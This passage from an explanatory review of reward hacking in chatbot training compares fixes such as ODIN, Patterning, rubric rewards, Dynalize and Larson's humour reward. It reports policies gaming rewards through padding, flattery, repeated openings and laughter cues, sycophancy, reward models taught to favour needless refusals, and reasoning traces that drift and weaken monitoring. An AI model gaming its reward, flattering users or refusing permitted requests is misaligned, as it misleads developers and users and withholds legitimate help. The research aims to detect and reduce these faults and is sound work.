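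Version 7 scored below Meta's starting Llama model on all eight standard tests that Meta compared, and version 14 did so on six. The table shows three of the eight.

| Test | Llama, 70 billion | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The timing of the 17.5-point drop in mathematics doesn't fit a simple trade-off between engagement and mathematical ability. Version 2 had scored only 35.4 on MATH, and the score rose through most of the following versions while Meta continued to optimise for engagement. The programming score, by contrast, fell from a peak of 70.0 in version 8 to 55.8 in version 14. Fine-tuning on social chat could lower either score even without the engagement reward. To separate the two effects, Meta would need a version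 trained on the same conversations without that reward, and it reports none.

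## Trials of reward models built to ignore style

Meta dealt with its chatbots' habits mainly by filtering data and counting features in each new version. Other researchers have changed the reward model so that style earns less credit and the policy has less to exploit. These changes may also remove some credit for quality.

### A separate output for length

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. They trained the sum of the two scores to predict which reply people chose, then discarded the length score before reinforcement learning. Suppose a padded reply gets 1.0 for quality and 0.5 for length, while a concise one gets 1.2 and 0.1. The padded reply has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.3, but the concise reply scores higher on quality alone.

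Training minimises the sum of three terms, where Q is the quality score and L the length score:

ranking loss = −log σ((Q + L of the chosen reply) − (Q + L of the rejected reply))

length loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

overlap loss = |w_Q · w_L|

The length loss trains L to track the number of tokens and Q not to depend on it. In the overlap loss, w_Q and w_L are the weights that turn the model's activations into the two scores. This loss pushes the two sets of weights towards right angles to each other, so that the scores draw on different information.

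On a test set of human preferences, an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with length, while ODIN's quality score had a correlation of −0.03. The quality score was only slightly less accurate, at 69.2% against 70.1% for the ordinary model. But it matched people's choice in 82.4% of the pairs where they had preferred the longer reply, and in only 45.4% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. People chose the longer reply in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the quality score still favoured the longer reply in about 73% of pairs, against 78% for the ordinary model.

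Both results can hold because the correlation pools replies to different questions. A reward model could bring the correlation to zero by giving lower scores to every reply to the questions that attract long answers. That would leave the ranking of replies to any single question unchanged, and methods like GRPO use that ranking.

The policy results are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning method. GPT-4 judged the replies. Because it favours long answers, the researchers compared policies with the same average length. Above 210 tokens, the ODIN policies always scored higher than those trained on the ordinary reward, even though the ordinary runs had more tuning and extra safeguards such as length penalties. Eight students also preferred the ODIN policies at matched lengths, most clearly at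 260 tokens. Raising the KL coefficient also kept replies short, but lowered the scores GPT-4 gave them.

ODIN works only for a feature that developers can measure. The researchers cite a proof that no method can separate the sources of a signal without either labels for them or assumptions about the model and data. To separate out a vague or flattering tone, developers would need labels for that tone and another output for it in the reward model.

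### Giving back some credit for length

Discarding the whole length score treats a question about Australia's capital like a request for a marathon training plan. Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), a method from 2025, returns some of the credit when the question calls for a longer answer. In simplified form, the reward becomes

quality score + k × length score

where k depends on the question. ODIN amounts to setting k at zero everywhere. An adaptive method would keep it near zero for the capital and raise it for the training plan. The policy can't increase k by changing its reply, because k depends only on the prompt. On questions with a high k, however, padding would still pay.

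Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) provide some outside evidence on ALBM in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained two Llama-based chatbots with PPO on several reward models, then ran the trained chatbots through eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. With ALBM, the average score rose from 67.5 to 68.6 for one chatbot and from 62.1 to 63.6 for the other. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores, because several of the printed averages don't match them.) The tests show that ALBM did no general harm, but they don't measure padding.

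### Sparse factors that can only add points

Duan and colleagues wanted to suppress shortcuts without naming them in advance. An ordinary reward model adds up thousands of activations with positive and negative weights, so a little credit for length can hide in many places. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model instead computes

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Each θ measures how strongly one reply shows a factor, and each Φ is the weight given to that factor across all replies. These numbers can't be negative, and the model learns a probability distribution for each one instead of a single value. Training combines the usual ranking loss with a penalty for distributions that stray from a prior concentrated near zero. A factor therefore gets a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

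The researchers argue that having few active factors should separate length from content within a reply, and that the pressure on Φ should remove factors that don't reliably predict preference across the dataset. In about a quarter of the test pairs they analysed, some factors favoured the wrong reply, but a near-zero Φ cancelled their effect.

This argument has a gap, because the prior penalises any factor that explains little, whether it concerns style or substance. If labellers reliably prefer long replies, a length factor explains a lot and can keep its weight. Sparsity should help most with accidental patterns that hold in only a few pairs, and the results are consistent with this. With a small Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. On RewardBench, a version trained on 1,000 pairs roughly matched an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000.

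The trained chatbots improved unevenly. The first Llama chatbot's average on the eight tests rose from 67.5 to 75.0, but 94% of the total gain came from a trivia test and a reading comprehension test. Its trivia score rose from 32.6 to 72.0. Training on general chat prompts is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the chatbot may have learned to give answers in a form that the test accepts. The second chatbot's average barely moved, from 62.1 to 62.3, and four of the five alternative reward models gave better results.

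Two experts also compared 50 pairs of replies and preferred the first trained chatbot to its starting version 51% of the time, with 18% ties. That comparison includes the ordinary benefit of preference training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward model.

### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

RM-Bench is a better test of the claim about shortcuts. Pairing each of its three styles of correct answer with each style of flawed answer gives nine comparisons, in three groups:

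- Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the flawed answer has the more elaborate style.

Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer one extra point for its content and gives the more elaborate answer a style bonus. The table shows the correct answer's lead for three sizes of bonus.

| Style bonus | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
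| +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 |

Shrinking the style bonus raises the Hard lead and lowers the Easy lead by the same amount. The Normal lead doesn't change, because style cancels out. A Hard score therefore means little by itself. The gap between the Easy and Hard scores shows how much the model relies on style, and the Normal score shows how well it judges content.

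By this standard, the Bayesian model's improvement did not come mainly from ignoring style. Its accuracy rose by 2.7 points to about 36% on Hard pairs, by 6.5 points to 82.9% on Easy pairs, and by only 0.4 points on Normal pairs, so the gap between Easy and Hard grew from about 43 points to 47. Nearly all of the overall gain came from the safety questions. Duan and colleagues emphasise that the correlation between score and length on the Hard replies fell from 0.49 to 0.12. As with ODIN, that correlation pools replies to different questions, and the model still preferred the flawed, more elaborate answer in about 64% of Hard pairs.

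### Reweighting the training pairs

*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) uses the three groups as the target for reweighting its 74,508 Skywork pairs, in five steps:

1. Train a reward model normally, here from Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters.
2. Nudge its weights at random hundreds of times, staying close to the trained model, and record the loss on the training pairs and on each RM-Bench group.
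3. For each training pair, measure how its loss moves with the loss on each group. If the two tend to fall together, giving the pair more weight should improve accuracy on that group.
4. Choose the desired changes, and calculate the smallest adjustment of the weights that should produce them.
5. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

The main target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies in those pairs.

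To test whether a simpler rule would work, they also set the weights by length alone, counting a pair less when the chosen reply was longer and more when the rejected reply was longer. The table gives accuracy from a single run of each method.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
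| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Patterning narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 46 points to 20. The length-only weights reversed the gap, so elaborate answers lost points for being elaborate. That reward model had the best Hard score of the three but was the worst on the other measures. The researchers had made the length-only weights very strong, and they acknowledge that milder weights might have given a better balance.

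Neither method improved the Normal score, so neither made the reward model better at recognising errors. Patterning mostly removed a stylistic shortcut. Its target included the fall in Easy accuracy. Over five repeats, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses features linked to Markdown inside a finished reward model, had a similar but smaller effect. In its best result under the standard set-up, Hard rose by 10.3 points and Easy fell by 5.5.

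The averages combine very different results across subjects. On chat questions, patterning brought Easy and Hard accuracy to almost the same level, about 66%. On coding questions, it changed nothing. Patterning did the most damage on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. For these questions, the correct reply is a full answer and the flawed one is a refusal.

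The researchers traced much of this 44-point fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a reply at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them, which taught the model to prefer some needless refusals. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13 points and kept the whole gain on Hard. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, developers can find and repair this kind of mistake.

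A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, also avoided most of the damage. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and Normal by 0.6, and lowered Easy by 5.6. But RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 with the simpler target.

The results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the researchers tested it on the same RM-Bench questions they had used to set the weights. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target. But the weights also helped other models, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, though by only 2.8 for a Llama model. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The researchers have not trained a chatbot with the resulting reward model.

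### Criteria that can only count one way

Patterning sets a goal for the reward model's behaviour but doesn't show why a reply gets a particular score. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built the reward from explicit criteria. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each reply on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers had the same language model rank replies according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to those rankings with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula.

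The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. An ordinary reward model could have rewarded sycophancy in the same way without anyone noticing.

One remedy is to fix the sign of each criterion's weight before fitting, so that desirable criteria can have only zero or positive weights and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights. The rankings still determine the size of each weight, but they can't give sycophancy a positive weight. Flattery could still be rewarded indirectly, because a flattering reply may also score well for warmth or encouragement. If the rankings favour flattery, the fit could raise the weights on those criteria.

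The criterion for sycophancy also needs care, because praise can be deserved. To score it, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new reply and checks whether the chatbot's verdict has changed. The researchers tested the trained chatbots in a similar way, asking them to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it.

The main sycophancy result comes from an added penalty, not from fixed signs alone. Increasing the penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three chatbots. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to written arguments. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the judge sometimes gave a sycophantic reply a good score. Gaebler and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for the version with fixed signs.

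A second experiment suggests that leaving a feature out of the rubric can also help keep it from influencing the reward. The researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that match gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little, with or without fixed signs. The rubric has a criterion for treating men and women differently, but none for which group benefits, so the fit could not directly store the stereotype. By the same logic, a rubric with no criterion for length or emojis can't reward them directly, though it may still reward them indirectly through criteria such as thoroughness.

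The chatbots were trained by rejection sampling from fixed sets of replies, so the policy, unlike those of Mahmoud and colleagues, could not search for replies that exploit the judge. General knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some trained chatbots scored below their starting versions.

### Choosing the correction for each dataset

Like probe projection and HARVE, BiasReducer weakens chosen directions in a trained reward model. It uses one direction for each named attribute, such as length. Liu and colleagues find each direction by training one dimension of a small encoder to track the attribute. The encoder learns from natural differences between replies and from rewrites that add or remove the attribute. A separate part of the training captures changes that all the rewrites share, which should make BiasReducer less likely to penalise traces of rewriting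 instead of the attribute.

Each edit uses the strength that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on a set of Skywork pairs within a fixed limit. To choose one or more edits for a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how closely the reward follows each one and how much each edit would change the scores.

Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. A single edit reached 58.7%, and further training based on the RRM method reached 56.8%. Scores on JudgeBiasBench, another test of several biases, rose by 6.9 points. On the Arena votes that conflict with style, the final average was 50.8%, about the same as random choice. The edits evidently removed much of the models' bias towards the wrong reply, but the results do not show that the models could identify the right one.

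BiasReducer is easy to apply because it chooses edits without preference labels, but without them it can't distinguish harmful influences from useful ones. In a dataset of requests for detailed tutorials, length might strongly affect the scores for good reason, and BiasReducer could still select the length edit. The limit on lost accuracy wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to the Skywork pairs, not to the new dataset.

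### What each method needs and costs

The costs in the table come from different tests, so they show what each method gave up but not which method gave up least.

| Method | What developers must know in advance | Where it acts | Policy trained on it? | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | The length of each reply | Two outputs during reward-model training | Yes, with PPO and ReMax | 0.9 points on human preferences |
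| ALBM | That length is the problem, and when a question calls for it | The credit given for length | Yes, with PPO | No overall loss on eight chatbot tests |
| Bayesian non-negative model | No particular bias | The final layer and the training loss | Yes, with PPO | None on unseen pairs, where accuracy rose |
| Patterning | Test pairs where style and correctness conflict | The weight of each training pair | No | 14.0 points on Easy, 1.5 on Normal and 1.4 on RewardBench 2 |
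| Rubric with fixed signs | A list of criteria, and whether each is good or bad | The weights on the criteria | Yes, by imitating selected replies | Some chatbots fell below their starting scores on general tests |
| BiasReducer | A list of attributes, with rewrites for each | The final layer of a finished reward model | Yes, with GRPO | Kept within a set limit on Skywork pairs |

ODIN and BiasReducer provide the most direct evidence that changing the reward model changes a chatbot's style. For both, researchers trained policies with the ordinary reward and with the altered one, and measured both the length and the judged quality of the responses. The policies had only three to seven billion parameters. The Bayesian model needs the least advance knowledge, but it also reduced reliance on style the least on RM-Bench.

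Teaching a reward model more about substance may work better than removing style. On RM-Bench, the first-generation Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 scored 70.5% on Easy, 74.2% on Normal and 49.3% on Hard, according to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice*. A second-generation version of the same size, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scored 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%. Removing a style bonus alone could not have raised all three scores. But Fein and colleagues found that second-generation Skywork models gave lower scores to correct maths answers for being long, so a high RM-Bench score doesn't guarantee that a reward model is neutral about length.

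## Trials of rewards that penalise style during training

The methods in the previous section change the reward before reinforcement learning begins. They can prevent a habit from starting, but only if the developers anticipated it or their data covered it. Developers can also amend the reward during training, deducting points for habits as the policy picks them up. This can catch habits that nobody anticipated, though a habit has to spread a little before anyone notices it. *RubricArmor* (2026), which presents a method for repairing faulty rubrics before training, treats the two approaches as complementary.

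### Fixed rules against praise and self-praise

Some developers write style rules once and do not revise them, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2, an open model it released in 2025. On open-ended requests, the model ranks its own replies by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Moonshot included two rules to prevent reward hacking. Replies must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and they must not explain why they are good or how they fulfilled the request.

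Moonshot concedes that its rubrics may favour replies that sound confident, even on ambiguous or subjective questions, because they reward direct, decisive answers and because, it says, the style rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". The two rules as published don't mention hedging. The critic may have classified such phrases as comments on the reply's own quality, or Moonshot may have used a broader version of the rules. The company doesn't report how often the model's replies overstated certainty. A rule against hedging would add to an existing problem, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give lower scores to correct answers that contain a single phrase of doubt.

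Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, arrived at almost the same rules by studying their own early runs, in which a Qwen model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They sorted the tricks in rollouts with abnormally high rewards into types and wrote a filter to detect two of them, praise of the user's question in the first sentence and praise of the reply itself anywhere in the reply. In later stages, any reply the filter caught scored zero overall. The researchers say this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures from a run without the filter.

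Scoring a reply zero for opening with a compliment can make training favour a worse reply. Suppose the best reply in a group deserves 0.9 but opens with "Great question!", and a mediocre one without the compliment deserves 0.4. The filter cuts the better reply's score to 0, so the update favours the mediocre one. Deducting 0.3 instead would still discourage the compliment but leave the better reply ahead at 0.6. The filter would also miss a compliment in the second sentence.

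### Criteria that change during training

A fixed list of criteria can't cover a habit that appears halfway through training. The debate experiments dealt with this by training a critic alongside the policy. A language model could also read the policy's replies and write new criteria.

*DR Tulu* (2025) updated its grading criteria while training a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. GPT-4.1 read each prompt with its group of replies and the current criteria, then proposed additions. Some rewarded strengths that the list didn't yet cover, while others penalised faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to score well on citations.

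To reduce the amount of judging, the system keeps only the criteria whose scores vary most across the replies. This suits GRPO, where points that every reply in the group receives cancel out. However, the system also drops a criterion once every reply violates it, when the habit is most widespread. Training with the evolving criteria gave better average results than training with the initial ones alone, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the positive criteria.

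*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler method. It leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy is never trained against a fixed list. This needs no extra calls to the judge, and nobody has to write penalties. But it can't penalise a habit that no criterion mentions, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that such gaps in a rubric can lead to worse answers even with a strong judge.

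### How Dynalize works

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, combined changing penalties with an ordinary reward model. Their method, Dynalize, comes from the digital health company Sword Health. They kept the reward model because they think it captures qualities that are hard to put into a rubric, especially in counselling and fiction. The reward for each rollout is

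reward = reward model's score − λ × number of penalties triggered

The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a reply that scores 1.0 but triggers two penalties ends up with 0, below a reply that scores 0.3 and triggers none.

The penalties come from a cycle that runs alongside training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model called the *proposer* (GLM 5.2) reads 32 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It also gets their scores, and labels showing which ones beat their group's average.
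2. The proposer looks for a flaw that the high-scoring replies share, and describes it so that a judge could recognise it in a single reply. The flaw must appear in at least two groups.
3. A second check rejects the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. Otherwise the penalty joins the *penalty buffer*, the list of active penalties, which can gain at most one per cycle.
4. A smaller LLM judge checks every new rollout against the whole list in one pass.
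5. A penalty leaves the buffer when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it any longer.

The proposer focuses on high-scoring replies because the reward model already discourages low-scoring ones. Training continues while the proposer runs, so the researchers could use a large model for it. They chose a smaller model for the judge because it has to read every reply.

Sample size affects how early Dynalize can react to a new habit. If rollouts are independent, a habit found in 2% of them has only about a 13% chance of appearing in at least two of the 16 sampled groups, while a habit found in 10% has an 84% chance. Dynalize will therefore usually miss a new habit while it is rare, although the proposer gets another chance to catch it every five steps.

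### Results in counselling and fiction

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The prompts came from 10,000 private conversations, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. The outside test was MindEval, in which the Qwen model counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and an LLM judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6. In the second task, the Qwen model wrote short stories, which were scored by a public reward model trained on readers' preferences. The outside test was the creative writing part of EQ-Bench, where an LLM judge gives scores from 0 to 100.

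In the table, "best" is the highest score that any saved version of the policy reached, and "late" is the average score for versions from steps 150 to 200.

| Reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, late | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When policies were trained on the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the outside scores peaked and fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Dynalize did better on both tests, even though its policies ended with lower scores from the reward models (0.92 against 1.00 in counselling, and 10.93 against 12.19 in fiction). By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in fiction implies that readers would prefer the unpenalised policy's stories about 78% of the time, but the EQ-Bench judge preferred the Dynalize policy.

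Comparing late scores overstates Dynalize's advantage for a developer who can tell when to stop training. Someone who tracked MindEval scores during the ordinary run could have kept its best version, which scored 3.69. Dynalize's late average is 0.15 points above that, compared with 0.45 points above the ordinary run's late average. In fiction, the advantage shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.9. The late scores matter more to a developer without a good outside test to show when to stop. Dynalize's policies also declined from their best scores, by 0.12 points on MindEval and 1.6 on EQ-Bench at step 200, though some of that is probably noise.

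About half of the MindEval gain came from one of its five criteria, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. On that criterion, Dynalize averaged 3.66 late in training, compared with 2.52 for the reward model alone. The score for clinical accuracy and competence rose much less, from 3.54 to 3.73.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so its ratings might have favoured a policy trained with its own penalties. To check this, the researchers had Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rate the same counselling conversations. The gaps between the two policies were at least as large as under GLM 5.2, at 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the counselling result is unlikely to be explained by a quirk of GLM 5.2's judging. The researchers did not run this check on the stories, and no clinicians or ordinary readers rated the outputs of either task.

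### "Okay", "galactic" and the hidden reasoning

Dynalize found 20 penalties in counselling and 15 in fiction. The first counselling penalty, at step 5, was for crediting patients with insights they hadn't expressed. Later ones were for asking several questions at once and putting asides between dashes. The fiction penalties included ones for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, and for villains who change their minds after one short speech.

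The researchers ran the judge on replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone, to see whether these habits would also appear without penalties. In counselling, more than 90% of its replies triggered at least one penalty. The average reply triggered more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start of training. Dynalize's policy averaged fewer than two. This comparison somewhat favours Dynalize, because its policy was trained to avoid these specific habits, and any other habits it acquired would not be counted.

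Counts of single words don't depend on the judge. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty covering that opening took effect. By the end of training, almost every story from the unpenalised policy contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A reward model scores one reply at a time, so it can't easily detect a habit like starting replies with "Okay", which is a fault only when repeated. Dynalize's proposer can detect the repetition because it reads replies to many prompts together. The judge then has to treat every reply that starts this way as faulty, including the harmless ones.

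The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. In fiction, the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. A simple explanation is that GRPO gives every token equal credit, so if a story scores well, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Naming the forum may also have helped the policy write what the forum's readers like. Baldo and colleagues worry about this because developers read such reasoning to monitor a model's behaviour, and repetitive reasoning may be less informative.

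Sample replies suggest that the habits can come with misreadings of what the patient said. One patient described meeting their wife after her dental appointment and going for ice cream. The policy trained on the reward model alone misread the story, asking what she had been like "on that first date", and then offered two other topics. Dynalize's policy asked whether it was a special place or just spontaneous. That reply is shorter and fits the story, but it still asks an either/or question, a habit that Dynalize penalised in another run. The researchers chose the examples, so they don't show how often such misreadings occurred.

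### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues then tested two other possible remedies, both in counselling. The first was to train on whole exchanges. The policy wrote up to four replies, with another model playing the patient, and the reward was the replies' average score. If the policy opened every reply with "Okay", the reward model's input would now include the repetition, which might lower the score.

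It didn't prevent the problem. MindEval scores again rose and then fell with the reward model alone, but stayed high with Dynalize. Many of the 13 penalties in this run resembled the earlier ones. The reward model's training data probably included few conversations in which a counsellor repeats the same opening, so it gave little evidence that people dislike the repetition. The penalties in this run also had a weakness, because each applied only once per conversation. A policy that had already used "Okay" in one reply received no further penalty for using it in the other three.

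The second remedy was to retrain the reward model. The researchers made about 15,000 new preference pairs from training rollouts and added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original on the test set (78.6% against 78.5%). A policy trained on it showed the same rise and fall on MindEval.

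One possible reason is that many of the pairs taught the reward model little. The researchers required every preferred reply to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model, so that model would already have ranked the preferred reply higher in many pairs. Pairs in which it had wrongly scored the flawed reply higher, like those used in HARVE, might have been more effective.

The researchers say the penalties found with the retrained model mostly differed from the first set, and conclude that a policy will find new exploits once developers correct the old ones. The published lists only partly support this. About half of the 15 penalties have close counterparts in the original list, including those for asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words and explaining the science behind an exercise, so retraining evidently failed to remove some old habits. Others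 were new, such as the penalty for answering with a single word like "Night."

### Weak points of the penalty list

The check for duplicates, which the researchers added to stop one fault from being penalised several times, is also imperfect. Five of the 20 counselling penalties cover versions of the same fault, lecturing the patient on why something matters or how a technique works. Each subtracts 0.5, so one lecture could lose several times that if the penalties were active together.

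Some penalties may discourage useful behaviour. One applies to disclaimers before an observation, such as "tell me if this misses the mark", and another to tentatively worded questions. A counsellor might have good reason to use both, since an interpretation of someone's feelings can easily be wrong. Moonshot's fixed rules carried the same risk, but here a language model wrote the penalties during training, and they could affect the policy without any person approving them. MindEval's scores for ethics and for the relationship with the patient didn't fall, but they are broad averages and might not reflect a loss of caution.

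The method also depends on how often the judge catches stylistic habits. If a habit adds 0.2 to the reward model's score and the penalty is 0.5, the judge must catch it more than 40% of the time for the habit to lower the average reward. The researchers don't report how often people agreed with the judge's verdicts.

Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single tasks with similar prompts, that Dynalize can't prevent a habit before it appears, and that judging every rollout adds to the cost of training. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment, because the reward model and the conversations are private. No run used the final list of penalties from the start of training, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from updating the list during training and how much from having a good list.

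### Rewarding humour and getting laughter

Dynalize responds only after unwanted behaviour appears in the policy. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) instead attacked the reward directly to find its weaknesses. Larson wanted a chatbot that could be good-humoured in ordinary conversation. A Qwen model worked through office tasks, such as sorting a supply cupboard, with another language model that sometimes joked, teased or complained. The Qwen model was not instructed to be funny.

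Larson tried two ways to measure humour, the first of which tested for surprise. A model predicted an ordinary next line and then a line with a twist, and a reply passed if its meaning was far from the ordinary line but closer to the twist. Real replies with their words shuffled passed about as often as witty replies (13 times out of 50, compared with 12 out of 50). The AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random witty reply above a random shuffled one, was 0.511, where 0.5 is random guessing. A test for surprise alone can't distinguish a joke from nonsense, because both are unexpected.

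A fluency check, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a text, perfectly separated the real replies from the shuffled ones. But a reward that combined the two tests also rejected some witty replies, perhaps because good jokes use improbable wording too. The combined version failed Larson's wider checks as well, so neither version went into training.

The second measure, which Larson did use, has an "audience" model continue the conversation as the other participant. The humour score depends on the probability that this continuation begins with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the policy's reply multiplied that probability by about 580 on average, and adding a laughing emoji multiplied it by about 310. These additions raised the probability without making the reply funnier, because people and language models both tend to laugh in response to laughter.

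In typical conversations, the predicted probability of laughter was less than one in a million. The score therefore uses the logarithm of that probability, rescaled so that most values fall between 0 and 1. On that scale, "Haha!" was worth about 0.35.

### The laughter filter and its gaps

Larson's first fix removed laughter from the policy's lines in the copy that the audience model reads. The policy could still include laughter, but no longer received any direct reward for it. This is gentler than a penalty because it does not penalise natural uses of laughter. Meta had done the same with emojis and found that they spread anyway.

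The filter left the partner's laughter in the text. When the partner laughed, the audience model predicted more laughter, and the policy got the credit. Removing the partner's laughter showed that it had been adding about 0.10 to the humour score on the turns that followed. All the measured features of the policy's own behaviour explained only 1.2% of the differences in humour score within groups, compared with 10% when the partner's behaviour and other features were included. Much of what the reward could detect was therefore outside the policy's control. Larson found no evidence that the policy was deliberately making its partner laugh, but the partner's laughter still added noise to every comparison. The revised filter removes laughter from both speakers.

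Larson then tested the revised filter with 14 laughter cues. It stopped nine almost completely, including "lol", "lmfao" and "\*laughs\*". "(laughs)" still raised the predicted probability of laughter about eightfold. The filter missed "xD" and three emojis, each of which still multiplied the probability by 80 to 270.

The four missed cues hardly ever appeared in about 150,000 of the policy's turns, so by Lyu and colleagues' exposure rule they were unlikely to spread. Longer training or a policy that uses more emojis could change that. Dynalize's proposer wouldn't have found these gaps, because it examines only the policy's outputs.

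### A humour gain below its target

Larson ran three rounds of GRPO, each starting from the previous round's model, and wrote down the targets beforehand. The training reward combined humour with credit for staying on topic and avoiding repetition. Humour had 30% of the weight in the first round, and the humour score barely moved. The second round doubled that weight, but the score rose by only 0.0032, against a target of 0.015. When Larson rescored the same conversations with the revised filter, the gain shrank to 0.0001.

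The third round used the revised filter throughout and trained more of the model's parameters. A combined score for humour, relevance, variety and format rose by 0.0903, well above its target of 0.02. Conversations with a combined score of zero fell from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The humour score rose by 0.0092, again missing its target of 0.015. Two repeat tests of the same model on new conversations gave gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086, also below the target.

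The combined score multiplies its parts, so we can estimate how much of the improvement came from humour. The humour score rose by 0.0092, which adds only about 0.003 to the combined score, or roughly 3% of the gain. The policy had mostly learned to avoid repetition, irrelevance and formatting faults. A developer who looked only at the combined score could easily have mistaken the gain for an improvement in humour.

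It is also uncertain whether a higher humour score would have meant funnier replies. Larson tested a second humour scorer, trained on people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions, and it tended to rank the chatbot's replies in the opposite order to the audience model.

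## Tests of whether a fix removes a bias or moves it

A fix can reduce the habit it targets and still leave a chatbot worse, because training may push the policy towards another artifact. Baldo and colleagues saw hints of this when some new habits appeared after they retrained their reward model. Lamparth and colleagues directly studied this problem, called bias substitution, starting with a common fix, a length penalty.

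### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with GRPO on general chat prompts. The reward came from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Llama model, minus a charge for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). Each policy then answered questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and gave a probability that each answer was right. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check general ability.

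| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of chat replies (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
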